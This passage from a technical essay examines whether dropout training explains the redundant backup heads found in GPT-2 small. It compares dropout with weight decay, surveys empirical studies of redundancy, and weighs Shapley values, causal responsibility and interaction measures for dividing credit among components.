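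Without dropout, training could have put all the weight on one input, in which case the later unit would have depended on that input alone. Dropout can therefore make a later decision overdetermined, even though training did not use the threshold.

### Weight decay gives the same split

Weight decay adds λ Σ wᵢ² to the loss, where λ sets its strength. When every input equals 1, this is the dropout penalty with λ in place of c, so each weight is 1/(n + λ). With λ = 1, each of the ten weights is again 1/11. The even split therefore isn't evidence that a model has adapted to losing inputs, because weight decay produces the same split without removing any.

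Dropout and weight decay give different results when the inputs differ in size. Suppose there are two inputs, of sizes 1 and 2, and the target, c and λ are all 1. Dropout penalises each input's contribution wᵢxᵢ, and makes both contributions 1/3. Weight decay penalises only the weights, and the larger input needs a smaller weight to make the same contribution, so the contributions are 1/6 and 4/6. *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) states the general result for linear regression, that dropout is equivalent to weight decay after each input has been rescaled to a standard size.

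Dropout and weight decay can also behave similarly in networks with hidden units. In simulations reported in *Analysis of dropout learning regarded as ensemble learning* (2017), the two left almost the same error. The paper describes not needing tuning as an advantage of dropout, although someone still has to choose q.

### Where dropout does reward duplicates

The methods give different results once the output can saturate. Suppose the unit has the same ten inputs, but its output is capped at 1. With q = 0.5, dropout doubles each input it keeps, so if every weight is 0.5, one remaining input is enough to bring the output to 1. The unit fails only when all ten inputs are dropped, which has probability 1/1,024, so the average loss is about 0.001. No other weights can do better, because the output is always 0 when every input is dropped.

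The ten inputs to the intact unit then add up to 5, and it outputs 1. Removing any eight does not change the output. Ablating the inputs one at a time would show no effect, as it did with the OR gate.

Weight decay doesn't lead to this arrangement. Once the weights sum to 1, raising them further adds to the penalty and brings no benefit, so the best weights are still 1/11 each. In this example, weight decay therefore shares the signal instead of duplicating it as dropout does. Wang and colleagues' guess is thus at least possible for a network with saturating units. However, the duplicates here are all active at once, while most of the documented backups in GPT-2 small change what they write when the name movers are removed.

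Language models are trained to predict probabilities, and the loss for a yes-or-no prediction of this kind has some of the same character. Wager and colleagues analysed it for a classifier that adds up its weighted inputs to get a logit. To a good approximation, the penalty for each input on each training example is

(c/2) × p(1 − p) × wᵢ²xᵢ²

where p is the predicted probability. The new factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the classifier is undecided and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Large weights are therefore cheap on examples where the prediction is confident, and they cost nothing on examples where the input is zero. Wager and colleagues concluded that dropout should suit inputs that are rare but informative. They tested this on simulated data with 50 such inputs, each active 4% of the time, among 1,000 uninformative ones. On test examples where at least one informative input was active, dropout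 was right 73% of the time and weight decay 66%. They add that dropout favours a rare input only if it works together with others to produce confident predictions, which is itself a form of co-adaptation.

Helmbold and Long (2014), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, found that the exact penalty for this loss can favour putting all the weight on one input over sharing it. If one input has all the weight, the penalty stays below ln 2, about 0.69, however large that weight becomes. When two inputs share the weight, the penalty usually grows without limit as their weights grow, because the inputs may disagree on some example, and dropping one can then turn a confident prediction into a confident mistake.

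Identical inputs are an exception, since they never give conflicting evidence. With a weight of 10 on only one of ten identical inputs, the average loss is about 0.35, because dropout removes that input half the time and leaves the classifier with no information. With a weight of 10 on all ten, the average loss is about 0.0007. Each input alone then gives the right answer a probability of 0.99995, so the probability is overdetermined. The logit isn't, since removing one input lowers it from 100 to 90. Dropout at this last step would therefore not explain why logit margins in GPT-2 small fall so little.

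### Hidden units with equal shares

Researchers have also solved networks with hidden layers, provided every unit is linear. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, applied dropout to the units of a single hidden layer. The penalty on each unit is c times the product of the squared lengths of its incoming and outgoing weight vectors. They proved that the product of the two lengths is the same for every hidden unit in any optimal network. Dropout thus favours many units of limited influence over a few important ones.

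Dropout also simplifies the overall computation. Suppose the network should multiply its input by 3 along one direction and by 0.2 along a perpendicular direction, and that the input varies equally along both. With ten hidden units and q = 0.5, their formula gives an optimal network that multiplies by 2.73 along the first direction and ignores the second. Each of the ten hidden units responds to the first direction and supplies a tenth of the output. Such a solution is low-rank, meaning that it uses few independent directions.

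The result depends on the width of the layer. With 100 hidden units, the same formula gives factors of 2.97 and 0.17, so the weak direction survives. *An Analysis of Dropout for Matrix Factorization* (Cavazza, Lane and colleagues, 2017) explains why width matters. Replacing each hidden unit with two copies and multiplying all their weights by about 0.71, the square root of a half, leaves the network's function unchanged but halves the penalty. At a fixed dropout rate, adding units therefore always helps, so dropout does not limit their number. The paper proposes a rate that rises with width and shows that it keeps the number of directions small. *Dropout as a Low-Rank Regularizer for Matrix Factorization* (Cavazza, Morerio and colleagues, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion for layers of variable size.

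Mianjy and Arora (2019) extended the analysis to deeper linear networks in *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization*. For a network with one output, the optimum is again an equal division among the units, with the output shrunk by a fixed factor. At q = 0.5, one hidden layer of ten units multiplies the output by 10/11, the same factor as for the ten inputs, and two such layers multiply it by about 0.83.

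These results don't carry over directly to networks with nonlinear units. *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks* (2016) shows that the dropout penalty in such networks can be negative and can depend on the labels as well as the inputs. Dropout can also produce negative weights even when the target output is a positive multiple of the inputs, which the paper describes as arguably a kind of co-adaptation.

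### Aligned neurons and vanishing ones

Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit Regularization of Dropout*, found that dropout makes neurons align in networks with curved activation functions. Aligned neurons have incoming weights that point in the same direction, so they respond to the same feature. The theory covers squared loss and dropout after the last hidden layer, where dropout penalizes the square of each neuron's contribution to the output.

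Two neurons that must together produce 2 on one example and 1 on another could specialise, with one adding (2, 0) over the two examples and the other (0, 1). The squares of their contributions then sum to 4 + 1 = 5. If each adds (1, 0.5), the squares sum to 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. More generally, if one neuron adds anything outside the direction of the target, the other has to cancel it, and the penalty counts both. The penalty is lowest when the neurons add in proportion to the target and share it equally, so their incoming weights tend to line up.

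Zhang and Xu observed this in a network of 1,000 neurons trained to fit a curve. With dropout, the neurons' weights clustered around a few directions, while without it they stayed near their random starting values. Ordinary training with very small batches, which is also noisy, did not align the neurons. Dropout fails to align them when there is only one training example, since neurons with different weights can contribute the same amount to the output for a single input.

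Under this penalty, aligned neurons share the effect, even though comparing their weights or activations would suggest they are duplicates. In the example, removing one of the two neurons halves the output on both inputs. Removing one would make no difference only if something later saturated, as in the capped unit.

Hara (2017), in *Analysis of Dropout in Online Learning*, reports what seems to be the opposite result, that dropout eliminates redundant weights. He simulated a network with four hidden units learning to imitate one with two, so two were unnecessary. Ordinary training left a large error. With dropout the error was smaller, two units kept the same weight length as the units they were imitating, and the other two shrank.

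The disagreement is partly about what "redundant" means. Zhang and Xu point out that a network of aligned neurons is equivalent to a narrower one, so for them the redundancy consists in having fewer distinct directions than neurons. Hara counts the extra neurons themselves. For a task with two features and four hidden units, the possible outcomes differ under ablation:

| Outcome | Removing one unit | Removing both units for one feature |
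|---|---|---|
| Two aligned units share each feature | half of one feature lost | the feature lost |
| Two units do the work and two have vanished | a whole feature lost, or nothing | not applicable |
| Two units duplicate each feature and a later unit saturates | nothing lost | the feature lost |

The theory for linear sums favours the top row over the middle one, because sharing a feature of strength 1 between two units gives a penalty of c/2, while leaving it to one unit gives a penalty of c. Hara's result conflicts with this if his spare units really vanish.

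His simulation doesn't show whether the two spare units stop contributing. When it ended, the squared length of their incoming weights was about 0.5, compared with 1 for the others, and he inferred that it would keep falling to zero. A unit's contribution also depends on its outgoing weight, and the spare units' outgoing weights were still fluctuating. Removing each of the four units and measuring the error would show whether the spare ones were still contributing.

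## Networks trained with and without dropout

Dropout can favour duplicate signals when a later unit saturates, but theory alone can't establish whether it produced the backup heads in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues suggested in 2022 that it had, by making the model robust to "dysfunctional parts" during training. They said that more work was needed to find where the compensation came from and whether other models showed it.

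McGrath and colleagues responded a year later with evidence from their Chinchilla model, whose later layers compensate when an earlier one is removed. Its training used neither dropout nor any method that randomly skips whole layers. They concluded that this disproved the hypothesis that dropout causes such compensation.

The results show that a language model can learn to compensate without dropout, but not whether dropout contributed to compensation in GPT-2 small. Ruling out dropout there because compensation can arise without it would be the same mistake as denying that Suzy's throw broke the bottle because Billy would have broken it anyway.

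In both models, part of the compensation comes from components that suppress the answer less. One of these in GPT-2 small is head 10.7, which McDougall and colleagues found to prevent repetition on ordinary text, so dropout isn't needed to explain why it exists. Dropout is most plausible as an explanation for the heads that write the correct name more strongly once the name movers are removed. The closest parallel in Chinchilla is attention layer 20, which contributes much more to the answer when layer 18 is removed. Because Chinchilla was trained without dropout, this is the strongest evidence against dropout as a general explanation.

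### What dropout removes in GPT-2

The standard implementation of GPT-2 applies dropout, with a probability of 0.1 of zeroing each number, to:

- the starting vector at each position;
- the attention weights of every head;
- the output of each attention layer and MLP layer, just before the layer adds it to the residual stream.

None of these dropout steps removes a whole head. An attention layer sums the outputs of its 12 heads, and dropout then zeroes each of the sum's 768 coordinates with probability 0.1. Every head in the layer therefore loses the same coordinates and keeps most of the others. If a head's contribution to the logit margin comes evenly from all the coordinates, the noise has a standard deviation of √((0.1/0.9)/768), or about 1.2% of the contribution. The noise is larger when coordinates partly cancel one another, but a backup component would still gain little by correcting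 it.

Dropout on attention weights can do much more damage. A name mover places on average 0.59 of its attention on "Mary" through a single weight, so if dropout zeroes that weight, the head copies nothing from "Mary" on that training step. The resulting noise is about 33% of the contribution. Dropout acts on each head separately, so on such a sentence exactly one of the three name movers loses "Mary" in 24.3% of training steps, two in 2.7%, and all three in 0.1%.

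Training GPT-2 with dropout could favour a later head that supplies the name when an earlier one fails to. Gong and colleagues found that the response of the backup heads grows as more name movers are removed, as training with dropout would produce. But any head that responds to how strongly the residual stream already favours a name would behave the same way, whether or not dropout caused it to develop.

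Training with dropout on attention weights gives little protection against losing a head that reads many positions. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 50 tokens, this dropout adds noise of only about 5%. So if dropout created the backups, heads that attend to one token should have more of them than heads that attend to many. Previous-token heads read mainly one position, yet Rushing and Nanda found that they do not seem to be repaired. This counts against the dropout explanation if it holds in GPT-2 small. Rushing and Nanda also found self-repair in Pythia and Llama models, but these differ from GPT-2 in much besides their dropout settings, so comparing the families would not isolate the effect of dropout.

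### Dropping whole heads and layers

Some training methods drop whole components. Stochastic depth skips entire layers at random, and LayerDrop does this in transformers so that people can later remove layers without retraining the rest. Other methods zero the entire output of randomly chosen attention heads.

In an invented example, two heads in successive layers should together write a total of 1, and the loss is the squared error. Training zeroes each head's output with probability 0.1, without rescaling.

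| Arrangement | Average loss |
|---|---|
| The earlier head writes 1 and the later head writes nothing | 0.100 |
| Each head writes about 0.53 | 0.053 |
| The earlier head writes 1, and the later head writes 1 only if the earlier one's output is missing | 0.010 |

Without dropout, all three arrangements can reach a loss of zero (with shares of 0.5 in the middle row), so training doesn't favor any of them. With dropout, the best arrangement is a backup that the earlier head keeps inactive, which is early preemption. The linear models of the previous section could not learn this arrangement because none of their inputs could respond to the absence of another. GPT-2's dropout on attention weights similarly favors a backup when a head gets its signal from one token.

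However, the two heads in the bottom row are not interchangeable. The later head can make up for the loss of the earlier one, but the earlier head can't do the same for the later one because it runs first. Heads in the same layer cannot respond to each other, so they can only share the signal. A network may therefore survive the loss of any one head or layer even if no two of them do the same thing.

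Networks with a running sum may tolerate the loss of a layer even when trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Veit and colleagues removed layers from trained image classifiers and found that the layers often did not depend on one another. The controlled comparisons below all use ordinary dropout on single activations, so they do not test whether dropping heads or layers during training makes those components interchangeable.

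### Comparisons at different dropout rates

Researchers have compared redundancy in otherwise similar networks trained with different amounts of dropout. The results conflict partly because the researchers measured different things.

Yvinec, Cord and colleagues (2021), in *RED*, compressed networks by merging duplicate neurons. Two neurons almost never have exactly equal weights, so the researchers first moved each weight to a nearby value where the layer's weights cluster. They then merged neurons whose incoming weights had become identical, adding up their outgoing weights to preserve the output. In ResNet-56, an image classifier with 852,000 parameters, this removed 58% of the parameters. Merging near-duplicates as well raised the figure to 78%, with no loss of accuracy.

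They then retrained the network with several rates of dropout on the last layer, and report averages over ten runs. Merging exact duplicates removed noticeably more parameters on average with dropout than without, though the amount varied widely between runs. They had thought dropout might reduce redundancy, since it is meant to keep neurons from co-adapting. The difference shrank when they also merged near-duplicates and vanished after a final step that simplified the remaining convolutions. Dropout may therefore have made existing near-duplicates more alike without creating many new ones. Like the aligned neurons of the previous section, duplicates in this sense can still matter individually.

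Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, measured the information that neurons have in common. Their method divides what two neurons X₁ and X₂ jointly reveal about a target Y into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is redundant information, which either neuron provides alone. U₁ and U₂ are the information that only the first or only the second neuron provides, and S is synergy, the information available only from both together. If both neurons copy the same random bit and Y is that bit, R is 1 bit and the rest are zero. If the neurons carry two independent random bits and Y is 1 only when the bits differ, neither neuron alone provides any information about Y, so S is 1 bit.

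The researchers trained networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons at dropout rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Each network learned either COPY, which repeats the first of two input bits, or XOR, which reports whether the bits differ. Redundancy among the hidden neurons rose with dropout on both tasks. Dropout also had a pruning effect, reducing the information that COPY networks carried about the second input bit, which that task doesn't need.

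Two neurons can share information without the next layer using both, so Proca and colleagues' deletion experiments are better evidence about causes than a measure of shared information. They removed neurons one after another from the trained networks, starting with either the most or the least synergistic. With dropout, the COPY networks kept working until they had lost more than half of their neurons. The XOR networks could lose many of their least synergistic neurons, but their performance fell quickly when the most synergistic ones were removed, so the step that combined the two inputs remained fragile despite the added redundancy.

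Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, measured how much of a layer's accuracy a random subset of its neurons can recover. (This is Vedant Nanda, not the Neel Nanda of the self-repair study.) They took the last hidden layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, randomly chose some of its 2,048 neurons, and trained a new linear classifier on them for a different set of images. With 10% of the neurons, the new classifier reached at least 90% of the full layer's accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object. On a dataset with 102 kinds of flower, it needed 80% of the neurons to reach that level.

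They also trained eight versions with dropout on that layer, at rates from 0.1 to 0.8, and one with DeCov, a penalty on correlations between neurons. They expected both methods to increase the redundancy, because each should spread similar information over different parts of the layer. Neither method changed the redundancy much at any strength.

This doesn't show that dropout leaves ablation effects unchanged, because the new classifier is trained separately and can use different neurons from the original output. Suppose ten neurons always have the same activation and the original output depends on only one. A new classifier could use any of them, but ablating the one the output depends on would destroy the signal. If dropout made the output depend equally on all ten, the recoverable information would stay the same, but ablating one neuron would remove only a tenth of the signal.

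Morcos and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, trained multilayer perceptrons to recognise handwritten digits with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, then ablated more and more units and recorded the accuracy. Dropout made the networks robust to ablation up to about the fraction of units dropped in training, but not beyond it. Morcos and colleagues argue that a network can satisfy dropout with just enough copies of a signal that training rarely removes all of them together. At a rate of 0.1, for example, three copies all disappear in one step out of 1,000, so a fourth would bring little benefit. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from a batch of examples, seemed to reduce reliance on single units in image classifiers.

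It is unclear how this limit applies to GPT-2 small. The three name movers are only 2% of its heads, well within a dropout rate of 0.1, but they are all of the heads that contribute most to the name task. If the limit applies to the fraction of these main heads that is lost, dropout would not have prepared the model for losing all three.

| Study | Kind of redundancy | Effect of dropout |
|---|---|---|
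| Yvinec and colleagues | Duplicate neurons, after rounding the weights | More exact duplicates on average, but the difference vanishes after further compression |
| Proca and colleagues | Information that hidden neurons share | Increases on both tasks |
| Nanda and colleagues | Accuracy recoverable from a random subset of neurons | Almost none |
| Morcos and colleagues | Small effects when units are removed | Protects up to the training rate |

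Only Morcos and colleagues, and Proca and colleagues in their deletion experiments, tested whether a network works without some of its parts. Neither group checked in these experiments whether the remaining units changed their outputs to compensate, so the results cannot distinguish a shared signal from a backup.

### Matched language models

*Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) comes closest to the experiment needed to test the hypothesis. It compares language models trained with and without dropout on a single pass through the data. The models without dropout did better at predicting text, on a test of grammar and, after further training, at answering questions. At sufficient scale, an editing method called MEND could also change what they had learned more easily.

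The paper proposes that dropout makes knowledge less localised, so that a model stores "multiple independent copies of facts". That would fit Wang and colleagues' guess. But the copies are a hypothesis to explain why editing is difficult, and there are other possible explanations. A fact that depends on small contributions from many weights would also be hard to edit, even if the model held only one copy.

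No published experiment seems to have compared the number of backup heads in matched language models trained with and without dropout. Gong and colleagues' conditional co-ablation could be used to count them, but they applied it only to models that had already been trained, so their results are not evidence about how the backup heads arose.

Such an experiment would also need several models for each setting, because with only one, a difference in the number of backups could be due to the random seed. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) reports results for small transformers that learned to sort, trained from ten seeds. Ablating a group of redundant components one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while ablating them together lowered it by an average of 43.8. That second loss ranged from 10 to 73 points across seeds.

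### Redundancy without dropout

One alternative to dropout as an explanation for redundancy is spare capacity. Nanda and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with versions whose last hidden layer was narrower, and found that redundancy decreased as the layer got narrower. When the layer had only eight neurons, a new classifier needed more than 90% of them to come close to the full layer's accuracy. Yvinec and colleagues found that, without dropout, duplicates were absent at the start of training but common after only ten passes through the data. GPT-2 small may similarly have more heads than it needs for copying names, and ordinary training puts little pressure on it to remove the extra ones.

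Spare capacity would explain why several heads copy names, but not why some of them write more when others are missing. McGrath and colleagues found this puzzling, because a model is never ablated in normal use, so the ability to survive ablation looks like a waste of parameters. They conjectured that training updates occasionally break a component, which would act as a "natural dropout" and favour networks that still work without it. They did not test this conjecture or the other explanation they mention, superposition, which others had suggested. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

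The additive residual stream is another candidate explanation. A signal can pass through each layer or go around it, so a stack of ten layers offers 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes from input to output, and removing one layer leaves 512. This helps explain why removing a layer seldom breaks the whole network. Addition by itself produces no compensation, but the stream makes compensation possible by letting a later head read whether earlier ones have already favoured a name. It does not explain why training would produce heads that use this information.

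Signals that serve several tasks could explain the redundancy. Wang and colleagues noted that training is unlikely to select for perfectly redundant parts, but that redundancy is more likely when researchers look at only some of a model's data or one of its tasks. For example, two heads may have different jobs overall but happen to do the same thing on sentences about Mary and John.

Training without dropout could also produce a backup like the one in the dropout example. Suppose one head copies a name when a sentence describes giving, and a later head copies a name that a passage has just introduced. Where only one of them applies, that head has to add 3 logits to give the right name a 95% probability against a single rival. Where both apply, they would together add 6 logits and raise the probability to 99.8%. If the right name still follows only 95% of the time, the model would be overconfident,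 so training would favour a later head that adds less when the residual stream already favours the name. Ablating the earlier head would then make the later one add its full 3 logits.

This explanation would also resolve McGrath and colleagues' puzzle about why a network would learn to compensate for ablations, which never happen in normal use. The earlier head's signal is also missing whenever a sentence contains nothing for that head to copy, so a later head that responds to the missing signal is useful in normal use.

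I find this explanation more convincing than dropout for the heads in GPT-2 small, though the evidence is indirect. The eight documented backups behave too differently from one another to look like spare name movers, and they sometimes copy names on ordinary text as well. One could test this by removing the backups, leaving the name movers in place, and measuring how well the model predicts names across a large sample of ordinary text. The model should get worse on passages where the name movers are inactive if the backups have functions of their own, but should change very little anywhere if they exist only to protect against dropout.

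## Dividing credit among redundant components

Whether a component counts as a cause has often depended on a cut-off, such as how high a margin must be or how much a unit must output to count as "on". A graded measure might avoid this by giving each component a share of the credit. Three such measures are in use, and two components, A and B, each sufficient for the output, are enough to compare them. Let the output Y be 1 if at least one component is intact and 0 if both are ablated.

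### Three measures

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings. Start with every component ablated, restore them one at a time, and record how much each adds. Then average over all possible orders. If A comes before B, A raises Y from 0 to 1 and B adds nothing. If B comes first, the amounts are reversed. Each component therefore has a Shapley value of 1/2. For n components, the formula is

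φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [Y(S and i) − Y(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of components that excludes i. Y(S) is the output when only the components in S are intact, and |S| is the number of components in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The components' values add up to the effect of ablating all of them.

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed the degree of responsibility in 2004. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other variables that must change from their actual values before the effect depends on the candidate. Here Y depends on A once B is ablated, so k is 1 and each component's responsibility is 1/2. Responsibilities are not shares of a total. In the dropout example, where a unit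 is active as long as six of its ten inputs remain, four other inputs must be removed before the unit's activity depends on any given one. Each input has a responsibility of 1/5 and a Shapley value of 1/10, so the responsibilities add up to 2 and the Shapley values to 1.

The interaction term is assigned to the pair as a whole and equals the joint effect minus the two separate effects, here 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. For two components, each one's Shapley value equals its separate effect plus half the interaction. The table applies all three measures to the versions of the toy unit B. For the degree of responsibility, B counts as on when its value is above 0.5.

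| Version of unit B | Loss from removing one input | Interaction | Shapley value of each | Responsibility of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0.018 | +0.946 | 0.491 | 1/2 |
| Nearly additive | 0.195 | +0.050 | 0.220 | 1/2 |
| AND | 0.964 | −0.946 | 0.491 | 1 |

The Shapley value is the same for an OR gate as for an AND gate, because it adds half of the interaction in one case and subtracts half in the other. Responsibility distinguishes the two gates, but it still needs the cut-off, so it treats the nearly additive unit as an OR gate. Only the interaction shows the kind and degree of redundancy, but it doesn't divide credit.

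### Why ablation results cannot separate preemption from overdetermination

Take two invented networks with the same output rule, Y = min(1, A + B), in which A writes 1. In the overdetermined network, B always writes 1 as well. In the preempted network, B comes later, reads A, and writes 1 − A, so it stays silent while A is active. Zero ablation gives these results:

| Ablated | Overdetermined: A, B | Y | Preempted: A, B | Y |
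|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| A | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| B | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| both | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The two Y columns are identical, so any measure calculated only from Y must give the same values for both networks. The Y column also stays the same if A and B are swapped. A measure that ignores the components' names must therefore give A and B equal credit in the preempted network, where A alone produced the output and B wrote nothing. The Shapley value and the degree of responsibility both give each component 1/2 when calculated from these columns. Conditional co-ablation has the same limitation because it compares outputs.

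Partial ablations do not distinguish the overdetermined network from the preempted one, because setting either or both components to values between 0 and 1 gives the same output in both networks. If a researcher sets A to s and lets B respond, the sum in the overdetermined network is s + 1, which the ceiling cuts to 1, and the sum in the preempted network is s + (1 − s) = 1. Setting only B to t leaves Y at 1 in both networks, and setting A to s and B to t gives min(1, s + t) in both.

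The networks differ only in what B writes when nothing is ablated. A researcher can read that activation without intervening, and can then ablate A while holding B at that value. Y is 1 in the overdetermined network and 0 in the preempted one. In the preempted network, B's actual value was already 0, so this run is the same as ablating both components. The table already includes that run, but the Y column doesn't show that B kept its actual value.

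The graded measures work better with this information. If we recalculate the Shapley values with every component that is not ablated frozen at its actual output, A gets 1 and B gets 0 in the preempted network, while each still gets 1/2 in the overdetermined network. Responsibility changes in the same way if we calculate it from the full equations, because holding B at its actual value requires no change, so k is 0 for A. But Shapley values calculated with frozen outputs, like direct effects, give a component no credit for what it does through later components.

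### Cases with the same structure

Ned Hall argued in 2007 that two situations can have structurally identical models and still call for different verdicts about causation. Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock address this problem in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2015). In a simple model, the bottle breaks if Suzy or Billy throws. In Halpern's poisoning example, the victim survives if the assassin withholds the poison or the bodyguard supplies the antidote. Both are OR gates with both inputs on, yet many people would count each throw as a cause of the bottle breaking, while hardly anyone would count the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival. Halpern and Hitchcock add a ranking of situations by how normal they are. The more normal the imagined situation that shows the effect depending on a candidate, the better a cause that candidate is.

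Urbaniak and colleagues give an example in which the same pattern causes a widely used tool to give misleading results. A hypothetical bank checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. It rejects Alice, a woman with bad credit. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her score and still rejected her. If her credit had been good, the bank would still have rejected her without checking it. She would have gotten the loan only if both had been different. SHAP, a method that applies Shapley values to a model's input features, tends to split the credit for the rejection about evenly between her gender and her score, though the bank never checked her score.

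Adding an intermediate variable resolves the case without a ranking of normality. Let the variable be "fails a credit check", which is false for Alice. If we hold it false and make her a man, she gets the loan, so her gender is a cause. Changing her score makes no difference because the bank never sees it. Such a variable works for the other stories too:

| Story | Intermediate variable | Actual value | Cause by itself |
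|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's stone arrives first | Billy's stone hits | false | Suzy's throw |
| Alice's loan | she fails a credit check | false | her gender |
| Antidote without poison | the antidote neutralises poison | false | the assassin's restraint |
| Both stones strike together | Billy's stone hits | true | neither throw |

*Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) works through the top row and finds that Suzy's hit is also a cause. In the bottom row, Billy's hit depends only on his throw, so the bottle still breaks when that hit is held at its actual value. In a network, B's activation is the intermediate variable.

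### What researchers have measured

Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou applied Shapley values to individual neurons in *Neuron Shapley* (2020). They estimated the values by adaptive sampling and used them to find neurons responsible for predictions biased against minorities and neurons that made a network vulnerable to attack. A high score could belong to a neuron that was active all along or to one that would have taken over if others had been removed, though the difference may not matter much for repairing a network.

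More recent work has concentrated on interactions. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the difference between noising and denoising a component is exactly its interaction with the rest of the network. For input a₁ of the OR unit, noising has an effect of 0.018 and denoising 0.964, a difference of −0.946. This is the pairwise interaction with the opposite sign. They also prove that the size of this interaction is at most the product of three quantities:

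- how far the change of prompt moves the component's output;
- how far it moves everything that goes around the component;
- the maximum curvature of the later computation.

If the later computation is linear, the interaction is zero, and noising and denoising agree.

The experiment on the name task in GPT-2 small used 1,000 sentences, each paired with a copy containing unrelated names. Denoising name mover 9.9 raised the margin by 2.575, but noising it lowered the margin by only 0.294. The head ranks first out of 144 by denoising and twelfth by noising. Denoising can also miss heads that noising detects. Induction head 5.5 has a noising effect of 1.082 but a denoising effect of only 0.020, because its signal is useless unless later heads also have theirs. How closely the two rankings agree also depends on the corrupted prompt. Their correlation was 0.919 when the copy swapped the two names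 and 0.509 when it used unrelated names.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured how much ablating each documented backup lowers the margin, first with the three name movers intact and then with all three ablated. The right-hand column below adds their interaction terms to the separate effects.

| Backup | Loss with name movers intact | Loss with name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
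| 9.7 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 10.1 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 10.2 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 10.6 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 10.10 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 11.2 | −0.36 | 0.24 |
| 11.9 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The effects of heads 9.0 and 9.7, which run too early to respond, barely change. Heads 10.1 and 10.10 could respond to two of the name movers but hardly do. At least under this kind of ablation, they seem to be ordinary contributors that no other component suppresses. More than half of the total growth comes from head 11.2, partly because it stops opposing the answer once the name movers are ablated and partly because it starts supporting it.

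Interactions also matter for large groups. Ablating the 26 heads of the published circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the margin when the circuit is intact and reduce it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated. Treated as a single component, they would have a Shapley value of about 0.18, the average of these two effects, and someone who saw only that value would conclude that they do almost nothing.

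The same study found a redundant pair of MLP layers in GPT-2 small's circuit for completing a range of years. Ablating MLP layer 1 alone lowered the score by 0.374, ablating layer 2 alone lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The interaction is 0.216, so the Shapley values are 0.482 for layer 1 and 0.625 for layer 2. These four scores aren't enough to tell whether layer 2 always does the same work as layer 1 or does more of it when layer 1 is ablated. Layer 2's activations would help answer that.

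### Uniqueness, redundancy and synergy

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, argue that a single signed number for each pair of components is not enough. Their example has three binary inputs and an output that is 1 when an odd number of them are on. If all three are first replaced by random bits, restoring any one or two leaves the average output unchanged, so each pair scores zero even though the three together determine the output. The proof covers only this case.

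They propose three numbers for each component instead, based on how much restoring it helps in every possible context, that is, with every possible set of the other components intact:

- uniqueness is the smallest gain in any context;
- redundancy is the gain when the component is restored alone, minus the smallest gain;
- synergy is the largest gain, minus the gain when it is restored alone.

If each of two components is sufficient on its own, each has a uniqueness of 0, a redundancy of 1 and a synergy of 0. If both are necessary, the values are 0, 0 and 1, and if each adds half, they are 1/2, 0 and 0. The Shapley value of each component is 1/2 in all three cases. Uniqueness, redundancy and synergy are calculated from outputs alone, so a preempted pair gets the same values as an overdetermined one.

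Aghilar and colleagues tried all 1,024 subsets of ten heads from the name circuit. The most redundant pair was duplicate-token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5, which makes sense because both detect that a name has occurred before. Induction and S-inhibition heads, which work in sequence, had the strongest synergy.

Other results fit less well with their description of heads with the same role as mainly redundant. Average synergy was higher than average redundancy among both the three name movers (0.272 versus 0.165) and the S-inhibition heads (0.200 versus 0.039). In an extension to 26 heads, synergy and redundancy within each role were about equal, although that set leaves out three of the documented backups.

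Head 9.6 had a uniqueness of −1.214, meaning that in its worst context restoring it lowers the margin. Aghilar and colleagues take this as a sign that 9.6 is a backup head, but it is one of the three main name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that ablating it alone raises the margin by 0.473. More likely, 9.6 triggers the copy-suppression head 10.7, which was not among the ten heads and so stayed active throughout.

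The interaction between two components is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. For duplicates, it is positive when measured by ablation and negative when measured by restoration. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical language models, instead counts a negative value from ablation as redundancy. In the model AlphaMed-8B, ablating a group of attention heads and a group of MLP components together reduced the margin by 1.806 less than the sum of the separate reductions. If each group had been sufficient alone, the value would have been positive, so the negative value suggests that one group relies on the other, or that little of the margin was left to lose. The paper cautions that this is a single measurement without replication.

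### The cost of trying every combination

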